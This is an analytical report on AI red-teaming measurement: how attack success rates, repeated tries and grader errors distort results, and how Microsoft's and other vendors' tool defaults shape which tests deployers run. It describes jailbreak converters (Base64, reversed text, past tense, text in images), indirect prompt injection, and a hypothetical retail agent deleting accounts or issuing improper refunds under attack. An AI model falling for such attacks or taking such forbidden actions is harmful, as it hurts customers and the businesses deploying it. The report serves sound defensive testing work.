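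As evidence for the revision, Microsoft uses phrases such as "high frequency" to describe how often the team saw each problem, but doesn't give the number of systems tested or the share that failed. The findings are good reasons to test for these problems, but a retailer can't use them to estimate its own risk.

Microsoft calls the failure-mode taxonomy "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist", and asks testers to add the new modes to their plans. The retailer could do this with a grid. The rows would be the six forbidden results in its table of tools, and the columns would be the six new modes, out of seven, that could apply to its agent. The retailer could then cross out whichever of the 36 combinations make no sense. Microsoft's hosted service already covers part of such a grid when it uses indirect prompt injection to try to trigger a prohibited action.

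OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, takes a broader approach. Its 2025 list of ten risks for applications built on language models includes "Excessive Agency", which Akka summarises as a model taking actions beyond its intended scope. OWASP has a separate list for agents, but this entry alone covers nearly every failure in the retailer's table. The entry is so broad that the retailer must write down the agent's intended scope before it can derive a test objective from it.

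## What an attack success rate measures

A run against the retailer's agent may involve thousands of messages, but most readers of the report will look first at the attack success rate. They will want to use it to compare two models, or the same agent before and after a repair. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates often cannot support such comparisons. All six researchers work at Microsoft, which uses the rate as the key metric in its red-teaming service.

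### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues begin with a hypothetical drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These figures describe the patients in the trial, but a doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better is using them to estimate how other patients would do. If the researchers had followed one group for two years and the other for three, the doctor would ignore the comparison, however many patients took part.

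An attack success rate is an estimate of an underlying probability. Which probability it estimates depends on what counts as success, what wider set of forbidden requests the test objectives represent, and the conditions of the attack, such as how many tries the attacker gets. Chouldechova and colleagues call these three together a probabilistic threat model.

They then set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Two-year and three-year survival probabilities, for example, fail this condition. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its own probability. A bigger sample reduces random error but doesn't help meet either condition. Precision also doesn't make a definition sensible. For example, a tester could accurately count the replies containing the word "hibiscus",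 but the count wouldn't measure safety.

### Counting tries or counting objectives

Microsoft defines attack success rate as successful attacks divided by all attacks. Jailbreak research more often reports the share of forbidden requests that the attacker eventually got the model to fulfil. The two methods can give very different figures for the same run.

Suppose the retailer sends each of 100 objectives once through each of four converters, and 36 of the 400 attempts succeed. The success rate per attempt is 9%. The share of objectives for which at least one attempt succeeded against the agent could be anywhere from 9%, if all four converters worked on the same nine objectives, to 36%, if every success involved a different objective.

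The retailer now adds six converters, and none of them succeeds. The run has 1,000 tries and still 36 successes, so the success rate per try falls from 9% to 3.6%, even though the agent is as vulnerable as before. A deployer could produce this apparent improvement by accident, by selecting every attack strategy on a vendor's list.

The rate per objective has the opposite bias, because an extra try can raise it but never lower it. The simplest remedy is to report each converter separately. If one converter had produced all 36 successes, its rate would be 36% and the other nine would each show 0%. The engineers would learn much more from those separate rates than from the overall 3.6%.

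### What repeated tries do

Because a model's answers vary, an attacker who fails can simply try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in K tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try independently succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for a single try, about 10% for ten, 39% for 50 and 98% for 392.

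Huang and colleagues reported that their method, which varies the settings a model uses to generate text, succeeded on 89% of requests to a version of Llama 2, while an established rival succeeded on 31%. But for each request they sampled eight replies under each of 49 settings and chose the most promising of the 392, whereas the rival method got one reply. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the two rates measure different things, so comparing them does not show which method is better.

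In their own experiment, they drew 49 replies to each of 100 requests under each setting. On the larger of the two Llama chat models they tested, the success rate for a single reply stayed near 20% under most settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. At higher temperatures, success became less likely for many requests, but more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

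Two agents with the same attack success rate on single attempts can have very different rates over repeated attempts. Suppose two agents each give way on 10% of single attempts, averaged over 100 objectives. If the first always gives way on ten objectives and never on the rest, an attacker who makes 50 attempts per objective still achieves only those ten. If the second has a 10% chance of giving way on each attempt, whatever the objective, the same attacker will almost certainly achieve all or nearly all 100.

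Repeating an undisguised request can work about as often as a sophisticated attack. In a study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreak methods succeeded on 88% of requests to the smaller Llama 2 chat model, with around 50 tries per request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the model 160 of the same requests undisguised, 50 times each at a high temperature, and got a rate of 83%. They used a different grader, so the five-point gap means little. A converter tested with many tries therefore needs to beat plain repetition before its success can be credited to the conversion.

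The right number of tries depends on the threat the retailer is testing for. A single try best represents an ordinary customer who words a request oddly, while a thief with a script might make hundreds. If the website locks an account after five suspicious messages, a rate based on five tries is more realistic for an attacker with one account, and the retailer should run the test with the lock switched on.

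### When no attack succeeds

A result of zero can look more reassuring than it is. If an attack really succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent tries is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an attack fails on all 20 tries, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 14%, so the attack could still work one time in ten. After five failures in five tries, the bound is about 45%. Getting it below 1% takes 299 tries without a success.

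These bounds also assume that the grader never misses a success and that the tries are independent. Twenty versions of one request to delete an account may all fail because the agent is well defended against that request. The same agent might still pay a refund to a stolen card on the first attempt, so the 20 versions are not independent samples of everything it must never do. Sending identical text at a temperature of zero, which makes the model choose its most likely words, mostly produces the same answer.

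### Objectives that break no rule

A high attack success rate can mean that the requests were harmless. Chu and colleagues wrote ten prompts for each of 16 categories of prohibited use. They reported that attacks in the "political activities" category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI banned such activities.

Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political prompts with the policy that was probably in force at the time. It prohibited campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at particular demographic groups. They judged that answering one prompt would clearly violate the policy, that seven prompts were borderline, and that two were clearly harmless.

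Many of the prompts asked whether the model could do something but left out the details it would need. One of the two harmless prompts asked if it could write policy proposals for a candidate, without naming the candidate or the subject, and Llama 3 asked for more information. The one clear violation asked how to target undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused. The retailer would make the same mistake if it tested its agent with "Can you delete accounts?" and counted "Yes, I can" as a failure.

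Harmless prompts also inflate the rate. The models in that study complied with 31% to 52% of the supposedly forbidden requests without any jailbreak, and for some models and categories the figure was 80% or more. One prompt in the adult content category asked for tips on using dating apps.

Differences between categories are hard to interpret even when all the prompts are sound. If an agent fails 12% of the violence tests and 2% of the hate tests, it may be weaker on violence, or the violence prompts may be harder to resist. Nobody has calibrated the two sets against each other. Chouldechova and colleagues make an exception for prompts that represent what real users send. The two rates then show which kind of failure happens more often in use, but not that the agent is inherently weaker in one area.

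Reusing the same prompts doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. If a developer has trained a new model on the test prompts, its attack success rate may fall while its behaviour on other requests stays the same. The retailer's engineers could cause a similar problem by adding instructions against the exact messages in last month's report.

### What grader errors do to the rate

Let a be the true success rate. The grader's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it recognises, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks it wrongly marks as successful. The rate that the report will show, on average, is:

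Expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Suppose 2% of attacks on the retailer's agent succeed, and the grader has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. In 1,000 attempts, 20 attacks succeed, and the grader flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 failed attacks. The measured attack success rate is therefore 6.7% (67 of 1,000), and almost three-quarters of the flagged attacks are false positives.

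This grader is right 949 times out of 1,000, but when real failures are rare, a small error rate on the many harmless replies produces more flags than the failures do. These false flags also make progress harder to see. If the engineers cut the true rate from 2% to 1%, the reported rate would fall only from 6.7% to about 5.9%.

Grader error can also make equally safe systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the grader judges 80% of each system's replies correctly but reports rates of 60% for one and 46% for the other. These figures imply a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30% on the first system, compared with 76% and 16% on the second. Checking the grader's overall accuracy on each system would not have revealed the problem.

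In practice, graders do treat models differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which graders often marked a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful. In the same study, grading by fixed rules gave a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the grader, the rates were 64% and 36%, so which model looked safer depended on the grader.

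Repeated tries increase false alarms as well as real successes. If a target never gives way but the grader has a false positive rate of 5%, a tester who makes ten tries per objective and counts a single flag as a success would report a success rate of 40%, by the formula for repeated tries. With 50 tries, the rate would be 92%. A grader's mistakes on similar replies probably tend to recur, which would make these figures lower, but the reported rate would still be too high.

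A tester who knows the grader's error rates can reverse the formula:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the retailer this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05), or 2%, which is correct. But the answer is very sensitive to the FPR. The retailer would calculate a true rate of 3.1% if it believed the FPR was 4%, and 0.8% if it believed the FPR was 6%. Estimating an FPR of 5% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 harmless replies labelled by hand. When the true rate is this low, having someone read the 67 flagged replies is much less work.

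### How often graders are wrong

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) was an early check of how accurately scanners judge whether attacks succeed. The Fujitsu researchers ran garak, PyRIT, Meta's CyberSecEval and the open-source scanner Giskard against four models, using about 5,000 prompts. They labelled 1,045 replies by hand and compared their labels with the tools' verdicts. At worst, garak had an error rate of 37% in detecting successful attacks. The team had left out ambiguous replies, which made grading somewhat easier than in a real run.

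Some of the mistakes were crude. One keyword rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it marked as safe a reply that expressed willingness to produce unethical content. Another grader, a language model, marked an answer as safe because it contained a refusal, even though it also contained the forbidden information.

The study also recorded jailbreak success rates on GPT-4o of 55% with garak, 49% with CyberSecEval, 9% with PyRIT and 8% with Giskard. The tools used different attacks as well as different graders, so these figures don't establish how vulnerable GPT-4o was. The study used 2024 versions of the tools, which their developers have since changed.

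*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026), a later Fujitsu study, isolated the effect of the grader. It ran a newer version of garak against three models and had two graders judge the same replies. One grader was garak's default, usually a fixed rule, and the other was the language model Grok-4.1. They disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 attack categories, and on more than half of replies in six. The disagreement rate ranged from 1.3% to 97% across categories.

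Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, as a referee to find out which grader was right. Across the 22 categories, its verdicts matched those of garak's default 72% of the time and Grok's 89%. These figures are approximate, because the referee matched a human's verdict on only 186 of 200 replies, but a gap of 17 points is too large to dismiss. The default was more accurate than Grok in four categories. Replacing 17 of the default graders gave slightly better results than replacing them all. Replacing them all added only $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15.

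Erez and colleagues conclude that a reported rate can be wrong by up to 33 percentage points in either direction. They calculate this margin from how often Grok and the referee disagreed in a category, assuming that every disagreement shifted the rate in the same direction. The margin is therefore an upper limit for the worst category, and the usual error should be smaller.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four specialised graders, all released in 2024, with human labels on 6,642 replies from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the graders often performed close to chance. Correcting the success rates on one model for false alarms moved the attack that had looked strongest to last place. That attack generates many variants of each prompt and keeps whichever reply a grader rates as most harmful, so it had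 the most chances to collect a false alarm.

The result applies more to difficult cases than to a whole run. The researchers labelled only replies that another automated grader had flagged, which removed most of the plain refusals that any grader gets right. By the paper's counts, people judged only 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful, about 22%, though its text swaps the percentages. Using several graders did not solve the problem either, because for some kinds of request nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

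#### Graders of agents

Graders of agents have done better in recent checks, although the results vary. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) had two people label each of 160 four-turn runs as safe or unsafe, and they agreed on 80% of them. On the runs where they agreed, the grader, GPT-5.4, gave the same verdict 85.2% of the time. A better grader can't resolve the other fifth of the runs, because their success rate depends on whose reading of the rules the tester adopts.

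For agents that operate a computer, *LPS-Bench* (2026) reports 96.2% agreement between DeepSeek-R1 and the human consensus. Its graders could give a third verdict, "execution failed", when an agent broke down before doing anything unsafe, so a breakdown did not count as safe behaviour. For longer conversations involving images, *DailySafe* (2026) reports that the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 matched 269 of 300 human safety verdicts (89.7%). The tasks and labels differ too much to rank the graders by these percentages.

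An agreement figure can also make a grader look more accurate than it is. *AgentBoundary* (2026) reports 96.7% agreement between human and automatic scores for the risk of an agent's tool calls, on a scale from 0 to 3. But it counts scores one point apart as agreement, so a grader that always answered 1 would agree with every human score except 3. For the retailer, the one point between 0 and 1 may separate a proper refund from an improper one.

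The retailer can avoid some of these errors by checking the agent's actions directly instead of having a model grade them. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) uses a language model to grade most of its tests, but for fake pop-up windows it checks whether the agent clicked inside the window. In the retailer's deletion test, a short program could compare the list of deleted accounts with the list of recorded confirmations. Such a check can still be wrong, for example if the test copy fails to record a confirmation, but the wording of the agent's reply cannot affect the result.

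### When one failure is enough

A tester could reasonably reply that red teaming was never meant to produce statistics. When the retailer's agent deleted an account in response to reversed text, the engineers learned that the order system accepts deletions without a recorded confirmation. They can fix this flaw without knowing whether the attack works 1% or 60% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this. They call such red teaming an "existence proof" and criticize people who turn the results into rates and compare them.

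Microsoft warns that the generative models its service uses as graders can give different results from run to run, and that false positives are always possible. It recommends reviewing results before acting on them, so someone at the retailer should confirm the failure by looking at the tool call and checking that the account is gone.

Looking for failures and measuring their frequency require different methods. A tester looking for failures can use a grader that flags too much, because a person will check the flags. The tester should also keep rewording attempts that nearly worked, but the resulting success rate then mostly reflects the tester's persistence. To measure how often attacks succeed, the tester has to choose the objectives and the number of tries in advance and stick to them.

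Even a deployer interested only in repairs will eventually want some numbers. Suppose the engineers send the reversed message 20 times before the repair and the agent deletes the account six times. The true rate is probably between 12% and 54%, so the estimate is imprecise. After the repair, they send the message 20 more times and the agent never deletes the account. If the rate were still 30%, fewer than one in a thousand sets of 20 trials would produce no deletions, so something has almost certainly changed. A small test can therefore detect a large improvement in one known fault, though the true rate after the repair could still be as high as 14%.

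### What a report should state

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define what they are measuring, make sure the quantities are comparable, check that complying with each prompt would be a violation, and report the grader's errors separately for each target and type of attack. They found that published studies often define the success rate ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the accompanying code. Readers usually can't correct such problems unless the testers kept detailed records.

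When the target is an agent, its description should include the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools and runs its tasks. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports that research by the security company Lasso found the harness can affect results as much as the underlying model. Lasso has a commercial interest in AI security, but its finding is consistent with what deployers already know, that changing an agent's tools or instructions can change how it behaves.

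The table shows what the retailer might write for its run of 400 tries. The figures are invented.

| What to state | The retailer's entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Model version, instructions, tools, harness and filter settings, all matching the live website |
| Objectives | 100, with their sources; two people checked that success would break a written rule |
| Attacks | Four named converters with their settings, each also tested with a harmless question |
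| Tries | One per objective and converter, at the live website's temperature |
| Reported successes | 36 of 400 tries, on 24 of 100 objectives; 20, 9, 7 and 0 by converter |
| Blocks and errors | Filter blocks count as failed attacks; no software errors |
| Grader | Name, version and rule for success; on 200 hand-labelled replies, it caught 27 of 30 real successes and wrongly flagged 9 of the other 170 |
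| Human review | A person read all 36 flagged replies and confirmed 16 |

The review cuts the rate from 9% to 4% of tries. It does not catch successes that the grader missed, so someone should also read a random sample of the other 364 replies. If the reviewer read 100 of those and found no missed successes, up to about 3% of the 364, or roughly ten, could still be real successes. The reported result could then be a range of 16 to about 26 successes in 400 tries.

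If the retailer tests a second model, it should change only the target row and then label a new sample of replies, because the grader may make different mistakes on the new model.

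## How vendor guidance shapes the choice of tests

The retailer used 100 objectives and four converters, but its report doesn't explain why it chose them. A team new to red-teaming will probably start with whatever the tool's documentation presents, including the default settings, sample code, names of the attack groups, training exercises, price and report layout. Microsoft documents all of these in enough detail to work out what a deployer who followed them would test.

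### What runs by default

In July 2025, Microsoft's *Run AI Red Teaming Agent locally (preview)* described a scan that required the user to specify only the target. By default, the software generated ten prompts in each of Microsoft's four basic content categories and sent all 40 undisguised. It applied converters only if the user requested them.

Microsoft also warns that a model's existing safety training might easily catch direct requests, so the default scan, which uses them, is the least likely to find anything. Microsoft recommends trying plain prompts before any attack strategy. This order is sensible, but a team that stops after the default scan has not tested the model against any attack strategy.

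The number of prompts in a scan is categories × objectives per category × (strategies + 1), where the 1 is for the plain version.

| What the user specifies | Calculation | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 4 × 10 × 1 | 40 |
| The three default groups of strategies | 4 × 10 × 6 | 240 |
| All 21 listed strategies | 4 × 10 × 22 | 880 |
| All 21 strategies, with the maximum of 100 objectives per category | 4 × 100 × 22 | 8,800 |

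Even the largest of these scans covers only the four content categories, so the retailer could send all 8,800 prompts without testing a request for an improper refund.

### Difficulty labels

Microsoft labels its attack strategies easy, moderate or difficult according to the effort an attacker needs. An easy attack might encode the prompt, while a moderate one requires resources such as another generative model. A difficult attack requires significant resources, such as knowledge of search algorithms. A user can request all the strategies at one level of difficulty with a single word.

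In July 2025, Microsoft classed 20 of the 21 listed strategies as easy, but the easy group contained only Base64, reversed characters and Morse code. The moderate group contained only the past-tense converter. The difficult group contained one strategy, which put the prompt into the past tense and then encoded it in Base64. This requires a language model and one encoding step but no search algorithm. A deployer who ran all three groups could truthfully report testing at every level of difficulty after trying only five strategies, built from four converters.

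The labels also don't indicate how well an attack works. Bullwinkel and colleagues, of Microsoft's red team, recommend prioritizing simple techniques because real attackers are more likely to use them. In one operation, a model that could read images usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the team wrote the same instructions on a picture. That attack took little effort, and a text-only scan would have missed it at any difficulty level.

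*Red-teaming a RAG app with the Azure AI Evaluation SDK* (Fox, 2025) gives an example of results sorted by these labels. Fox, who works at Microsoft, scanned a sample chatbot for a fictional outdoor shop, running the chatbot on several models. Seven of 56 attacks succeeded against the weakest model.

| Label | Successful attacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 of 24 | 8% |
| Moderate | 2 of 16 | 13% |
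| Difficult | 3 of 16 | 19% |

The rates rise with difficulty, but the moderate and difficult rates would be equal without one reply, which the grader counted as a success because the model had tried to answer. That reply, one of three successes at the difficult level, recommended a satellite navigator and added that it was unsuitable for what the user wanted to make.

Fox combined past tense and URL encoding instead of using the default difficult group, because those two had worked best in earlier scans. An experienced user might choose this way, but a team running its first scan has no earlier results to go by.

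### Sample code

Microsoft announced its tests for agents in November 2025 with a code sample that uses three attack strategies, "Flip" (reversed characters), "Base64" and "IndirectJailbreak" (indirect prompt injection). As of May 2026, the how-to page for cloud runs has the same three in the same order, also set to five turns. Microsoft's list for the hosted service has 24 strategies, including these three.

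On the how-to page, Microsoft introduces these three strategies with "for example" and tells users to "choose the ones you want to test", without recommending the three over the others. But a user who pastes the sample into a program selects these three, and has to look up the other strategies to change the selection.

For the retailer, the sample is a reasonable start. Its reversed text would probably reveal the account-deletion fault, and its indirect injections would test what the agent does with a stranger's email. However, it leaves out rewording and translation, which are better tests of a well-defended model.

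The two samples also set up different graders. The announcement's sample has four graders for harmful content and three for agents, which cover prohibited actions, task adherence and leaks of sensitive data. The agent graders are on by default, but the user can turn them off. The how-to page's sample has only the three agent graders. Two retailers who copied different pages would therefore send the same kinds of attack but count different failures.

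Writers of documentation reuse one another's samples. The how-to page's code refers to an agent version that it never defines, while the announcement's longer sample does define it, so the two probably share an origin. A tutorial from Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI applications, contains lines of code and a sentence of explanation that match Microsoft's July 2025 page word for word. This reuse doesn't establish that deployers run the samples unchanged.

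### A workshop in which every attack fails

In Microsoft's workshop exercise *Task 01*, the first target is a short function that returns the same refusal to every input. The software sends it 20 plain prompts, five in each of the four content categories, and the learner confirms that all 20 attacks failed.

This is a fair way to check that the software runs and produces a report, but it does not test whether the grader can recognise a successful attack. To test that, the learner would need a second function that returns a reply known to be unacceptable, which would take only another line or two of code.

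The learner then scans a real model twice, connecting to it a different way each time and still using no attack strategies. Microsoft tells learners to expect every attack to fail again, but adds that some rows may be marked "Succeeded", which it says means the model did not respond. A learner could conclude that these rows need no attention, when a tester should read them first.

The exercise ends by calling these results a baseline. Its success criteria are to create the red-teaming agent, configure it with attack prompts and establish the baseline. A learner can meet all three without writing a test objective or finding a fault. Later exercises can add harder attacks, but the first one teaches learners to expect a clean report.

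### Wizards, prices and scorecards

Microsoft also offers a wizard, a series of forms for setting up a run without code. Microsoft says the wizard lets "non-technical stakeholders" run quick tests for compliance and governance. Involving them could improve the choice of tests, since the manager who approves the retailer's refunds knows the refund policy better than the engineer who connected the tools.

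The manager still starts from the software's draft, and a missing entry is harder to notice than a wrong one. Spending an hour listing the shop's worst possible losses before opening the wizard would reduce the risk of overlooking an omission.

Price discourages large tests. At the launch in April 2025, Microsoft said it would bill customers for using the evaluators that grade the replies. The scan of 8,800 prompts requires grading 220 times as many replies as the default scan of 40. A team with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between more objectives, more strategies and more repeated tries, and keeping the defaults costs the least.

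The layout of a red-teaming scorecard may influence which tests are run next. The summary in Microsoft's July 2025 sample scorecard begins with the overall attack success rate, followed by a rate for each of the four content categories and each level of difficulty. It gives percentages without the number of attempts, although the individual exchanges appear further down. A manager who has to present this summary every quarter has a reason to run tests that fill its rows, and it has no row for dangerous assembly advice.

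Customers and auditors can also influence the choice of tests. Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems* describes how ASAPP, which supplies AI for customer service, builds its tests on Promptfoo. The company tracks the attack success rate for each model update and matches its results to lists from OWASP and the US standards institute NIST, to provide what it calls "audit-ready" measures. This is a product announcement, so it is better evidence of what ASAPP thinks buyers want than of how it tests.

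### Choosing tests in garak and Promptfoo

Other tools leave more of the choice to the user. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) compare several of these tools in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*. All three researchers work for Dreadnode, which sells a competing product, and they describe the older tools partly to explain why theirs is easier to use. Dheekonda also helped write Microsoft's paper on red-teaming 100 products.

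Reportedly, garak has dozens of probe categories, covering security flaws, bias, invented facts and prompt injection, and the user configures a run on the command line. Unlike Microsoft's test of prohibited actions, garak does not require a written policy before the run.

Promptfoo users define their tests in a configuration file, and plugins generate the attacks. The file helps the retailer because a colleague can read it before the run and ask why it contains nothing about refunds. But users can copy a configuration file from a tutorial as easily as they can copy a few lines of code.

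A wider range of ready-made tests also makes a deployer more likely to find the right one, though someone still has to recognise it. According to Help Net Security, Promptfoo screens ASAPP's systems for more than 50 types of vulnerability. ASAPP's tests include attempts to make an agent commit the company to something the agent has no authority to promise. A furniture shop would want that test, since a customer might get its agent to promise a sofa at half price. None of Microsoft's four default content categories covers this.

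### What Microsoft's own red team advises

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend that red teams start from the possible consequences of a failure instead of from attack strategies, which they say makes useful findings more likely. A team first considers what the system can do and where people use it, then works backwards to the ways an attacker could cause harm.

The retailer could start with the theft of the £2,000 sofa and list the ways a thief might get the delivery address changed, such as lying in the chat or hiding an instruction in an email. That list would supply most of the retailer's attacks, and using a converter would be optional. A user who starts from Microsoft's sample code has the attack strategies before considering the theft.

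Bullwinkel and colleagues also advise matching attacks to the target's abilities, so the Base64 encoding in Microsoft's sample would probably be useless against a small model that cannot decode it.

The red team also looks for failures that no attacker causes. It considers harmful content probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when a hostile user sets out to get it. In one operation, the team held long conversations with a chatbot while playing users in distress. In another, it asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. It sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Neither operation needed a converter, and counting refusals would have revealed little about either problem.

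Microsoft calls the attack success rate the "key metric" for the product, but none of the five case studies in the red team's paper gives one. They describe the system, the person the team imitated, the steps of the attack, the weakness and the resulting harm.

The two approaches are partly compatible. Bullwinkel and colleagues leave benchmarking to partner teams at Microsoft, but they use PyRIT heavily to support their human testers. They also say that testing at scale helps to estimate how likely a failure is. Microsoft sells the automated part of red teaming as "AI Red Teaming Agent", and a buyer could easily assume that it covers the human part too.

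### What deployers do

The documents show what Microsoft offers and suggests but not how many customers change the defaults, so any effect on deployers is an inference. The survey Microsoft cited at the launch covered whether businesses evaluated their models by hand or automatically, so it does not settle the question either.

Interviews give some idea of how testers choose tests. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. They recruited most participants through social networks and personal referrals, and more than half had under a year's experience. The participants included university researchers and contractors as well as technology company staff, so they are not a representative sample of deployers.

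The paper counts answers about tools from 15 red-teamers. Eleven had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them, saying that the tools were inaccurate, performed poorly or didn't suit their needs. One exception used ChatGPT to produce many versions of a single piece of misinformation, and the whole team adopted the method. If these answers are typical, a tool's defaults matter less than its documentation suggests, because many testers don't use the tool.

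Employers and regulators had more influence on what these people tested. One participant, an outside expert on a government chatbot, received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and monitoring firms, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would reproduce them. At a social media company, a team of four split up a keyword list and discussed only the words on it. These lists worked as taxonomies, but tests based on them would miss bad advice given to a customer in inoffensive words.

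Managers influenced the choice of tests in other ways. One told the team to avoid attacks already documented online, on the assumption that the engineers would have fixed those faults. This is the opposite of copying a vendor's sample, but it can miss old faults that return. Another participant said a manager had hinted that the defenders should win. An engineer at an online shop said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant on safety, because regulators would be unlikely to single it out. A better default would not help much in a company with that aim.

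Most teams started red-teaming late. Eleven participants said it came after the software was built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. A team with a week left before release is more likely to accept a ready-made list than to write its own, though Ren and colleagues did not test this.

The nearest comparison is research on fairness toolkits, which help developers check whether a system treats groups of people differently. Ren and colleagues cite a study by Deng and colleagues in which practitioners struggled to apply general-purpose toolkits to their own projects. They also cite Yildirim and colleagues, who found that practitioners used published AI design guidelines to make decisions, and also to teach colleagues and work with other teams. If red-teaming guidance works in the same way, it may influence people who never use the tool. The comparison is loose, because red-teaming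 tools attack a system rather than examine how it treats different groups.

For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who create or evaluate red-teaming datasets. Some wrote prompts from scratch, while others adapted existing sets. The researchers conclude that the practitioners' ideas of risk led them to overlook the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular users. A stock set of objectives is also a red-teaming dataset, so a deployer who accepts one may inherit the same gaps.

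### An experiment on instructions

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, come closer to measuring the effect of guidance. They varied the instructions given to a simulated attacker and kept the rest of the attack process the same. They started with five sets of instructions that organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for human red-teamers. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm, at three levels of detail. For example, the broadest level might name physical harm, the middle level loss of life, and the narrowest level a specific way of causing death.

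This produced 45 sets of instructions. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each set and sent each one to five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

The wording of the instructions predicted how often attacks succeeded. Attacks succeeded more often with the broadest and narrowest descriptions of harm than with the middle level, and more often with short or long instructions than with medium ones. Instructions with examples had higher success rates, and those with explicit definitions of harm had lower ones. The same patterns appeared with a frontier model as attacker and target.

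The results for length, examples and definitions should be read with some caution. The researchers deliberately set the kind of harm and the level of detail, but the other features came with the five original texts. With so few originals, it is hard to separate the effect of examples from that of the texts' other differences. A higher success rate also doesn't mean that the attacks found a wider range of faults, since 100 successes might all exploit the same weakness.

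The experiment makes it more plausible that vendors' guidance affects testing, particularly when software writes attacks from a deployer's taxonomy, because the definitions then serve as instructions. However, the experiment did not test default settings, and its attackers were models. The retailer could try a small version by running its refund entry twice, once with a general rule and once with a worked example, and comparing the faults found. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions along with the results, and the same reasoning supports publishing default settings.

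### The case for defaults

Vendors can reply that the realistic alternative to a default scan is often no test. Fox argues that most companies lack both the money and the expertise to have people red-team every application again whenever its model or instructions change. At the launch, Microsoft likewise called expert red-teaming a bottleneck and presented the service as suitable for experts and for teams at an early stage.

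Fox's scan supports this argument. Five of the weakest model's seven failures concerned self-harm, a category in which 5 of 16 attacks succeeded. A team building a chatbot for an outdoor shop might well not have thought to test that subject. The scan also quickly showed the difference between models. Attacks succeeded 12.5% of the time against the weakest model, 2% against a larger open model and 0% against GPT-4o-mini behind Microsoft's content filter.

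The documentation also encourages users to go beyond 40 plain prompts. Microsoft says that the most effective approach is to find possible risks with automated tools and have experts analyse them. Fox would run a much more comprehensive scan, with more strategies and combinations, before putting a new model into production.

Defaults therefore do more good than harm as a first test, but they become a problem when a deployer treats that test as enough. Forty refusals of plain requests are weak evidence that a system is ready for release. Microsoft's message on this point is mixed, because the launch announcement also presents the scorecard as a help in deciding whether to release a system.

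Microsoft could reduce the problem by asking the user for input before a content scan, as it already does for tests of prohibited actions. The software could ask the user to name the worst thing the application might say to a customer, then write a few objectives from the answer. This would take a new user a few minutes and would let the retailer mention bookcases.

### Tools that choose the attacks

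Some newer tools choose the attacks for the operator. In Dreadnode's system, the operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and an AI agent picks from more than 45 attack methods and 450 converters, writes and runs the code, and sorts the results. Dheekonda and colleagues argue that there are too many options for people to navigate, and that people should spend their time deciding what to test. Dreadnode charges for computing and storage but not per attack, so expanding a test adds less to the bill than it would if each verdict were charged for.

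In the case study, the agent ran 674 attacks on Llama Scout, an open model from Meta. The attacks covered 68 goals and took about three hours, and nobody wrote any code. The paper's title promises a reduction "from weeks to hours", but the case study includes no manual run for comparison.

The agent used only three attack methods and four converters, including Base64, from a much larger catalogue. The goals came from Dreadnode's own datasets of harmful content and bias. The agent also has built-in advice, such as using multi-turn attacks on a model that resists single messages. This advice is sensible, but it acts as another set of defaults, which an operator is less likely to notice than a line of sample code. Anyone can check the agent's choices by reading the scripts it writes.

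Dheekonda and colleagues report a headline success rate of about 85%, but they class only 401 of the 674 attacks as jailbreaks and 20 as partial successes, or 62% in total. The 85% matches the number of "findings", 573, which includes 152 of low severity. Judging by the paper's totals, it also counts those 152 replies as refusals. The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the replies. An operator can correct individual verdicts, and the software then recalculates the totals, but a team that chose the tool to save time may not read all 573 findings.

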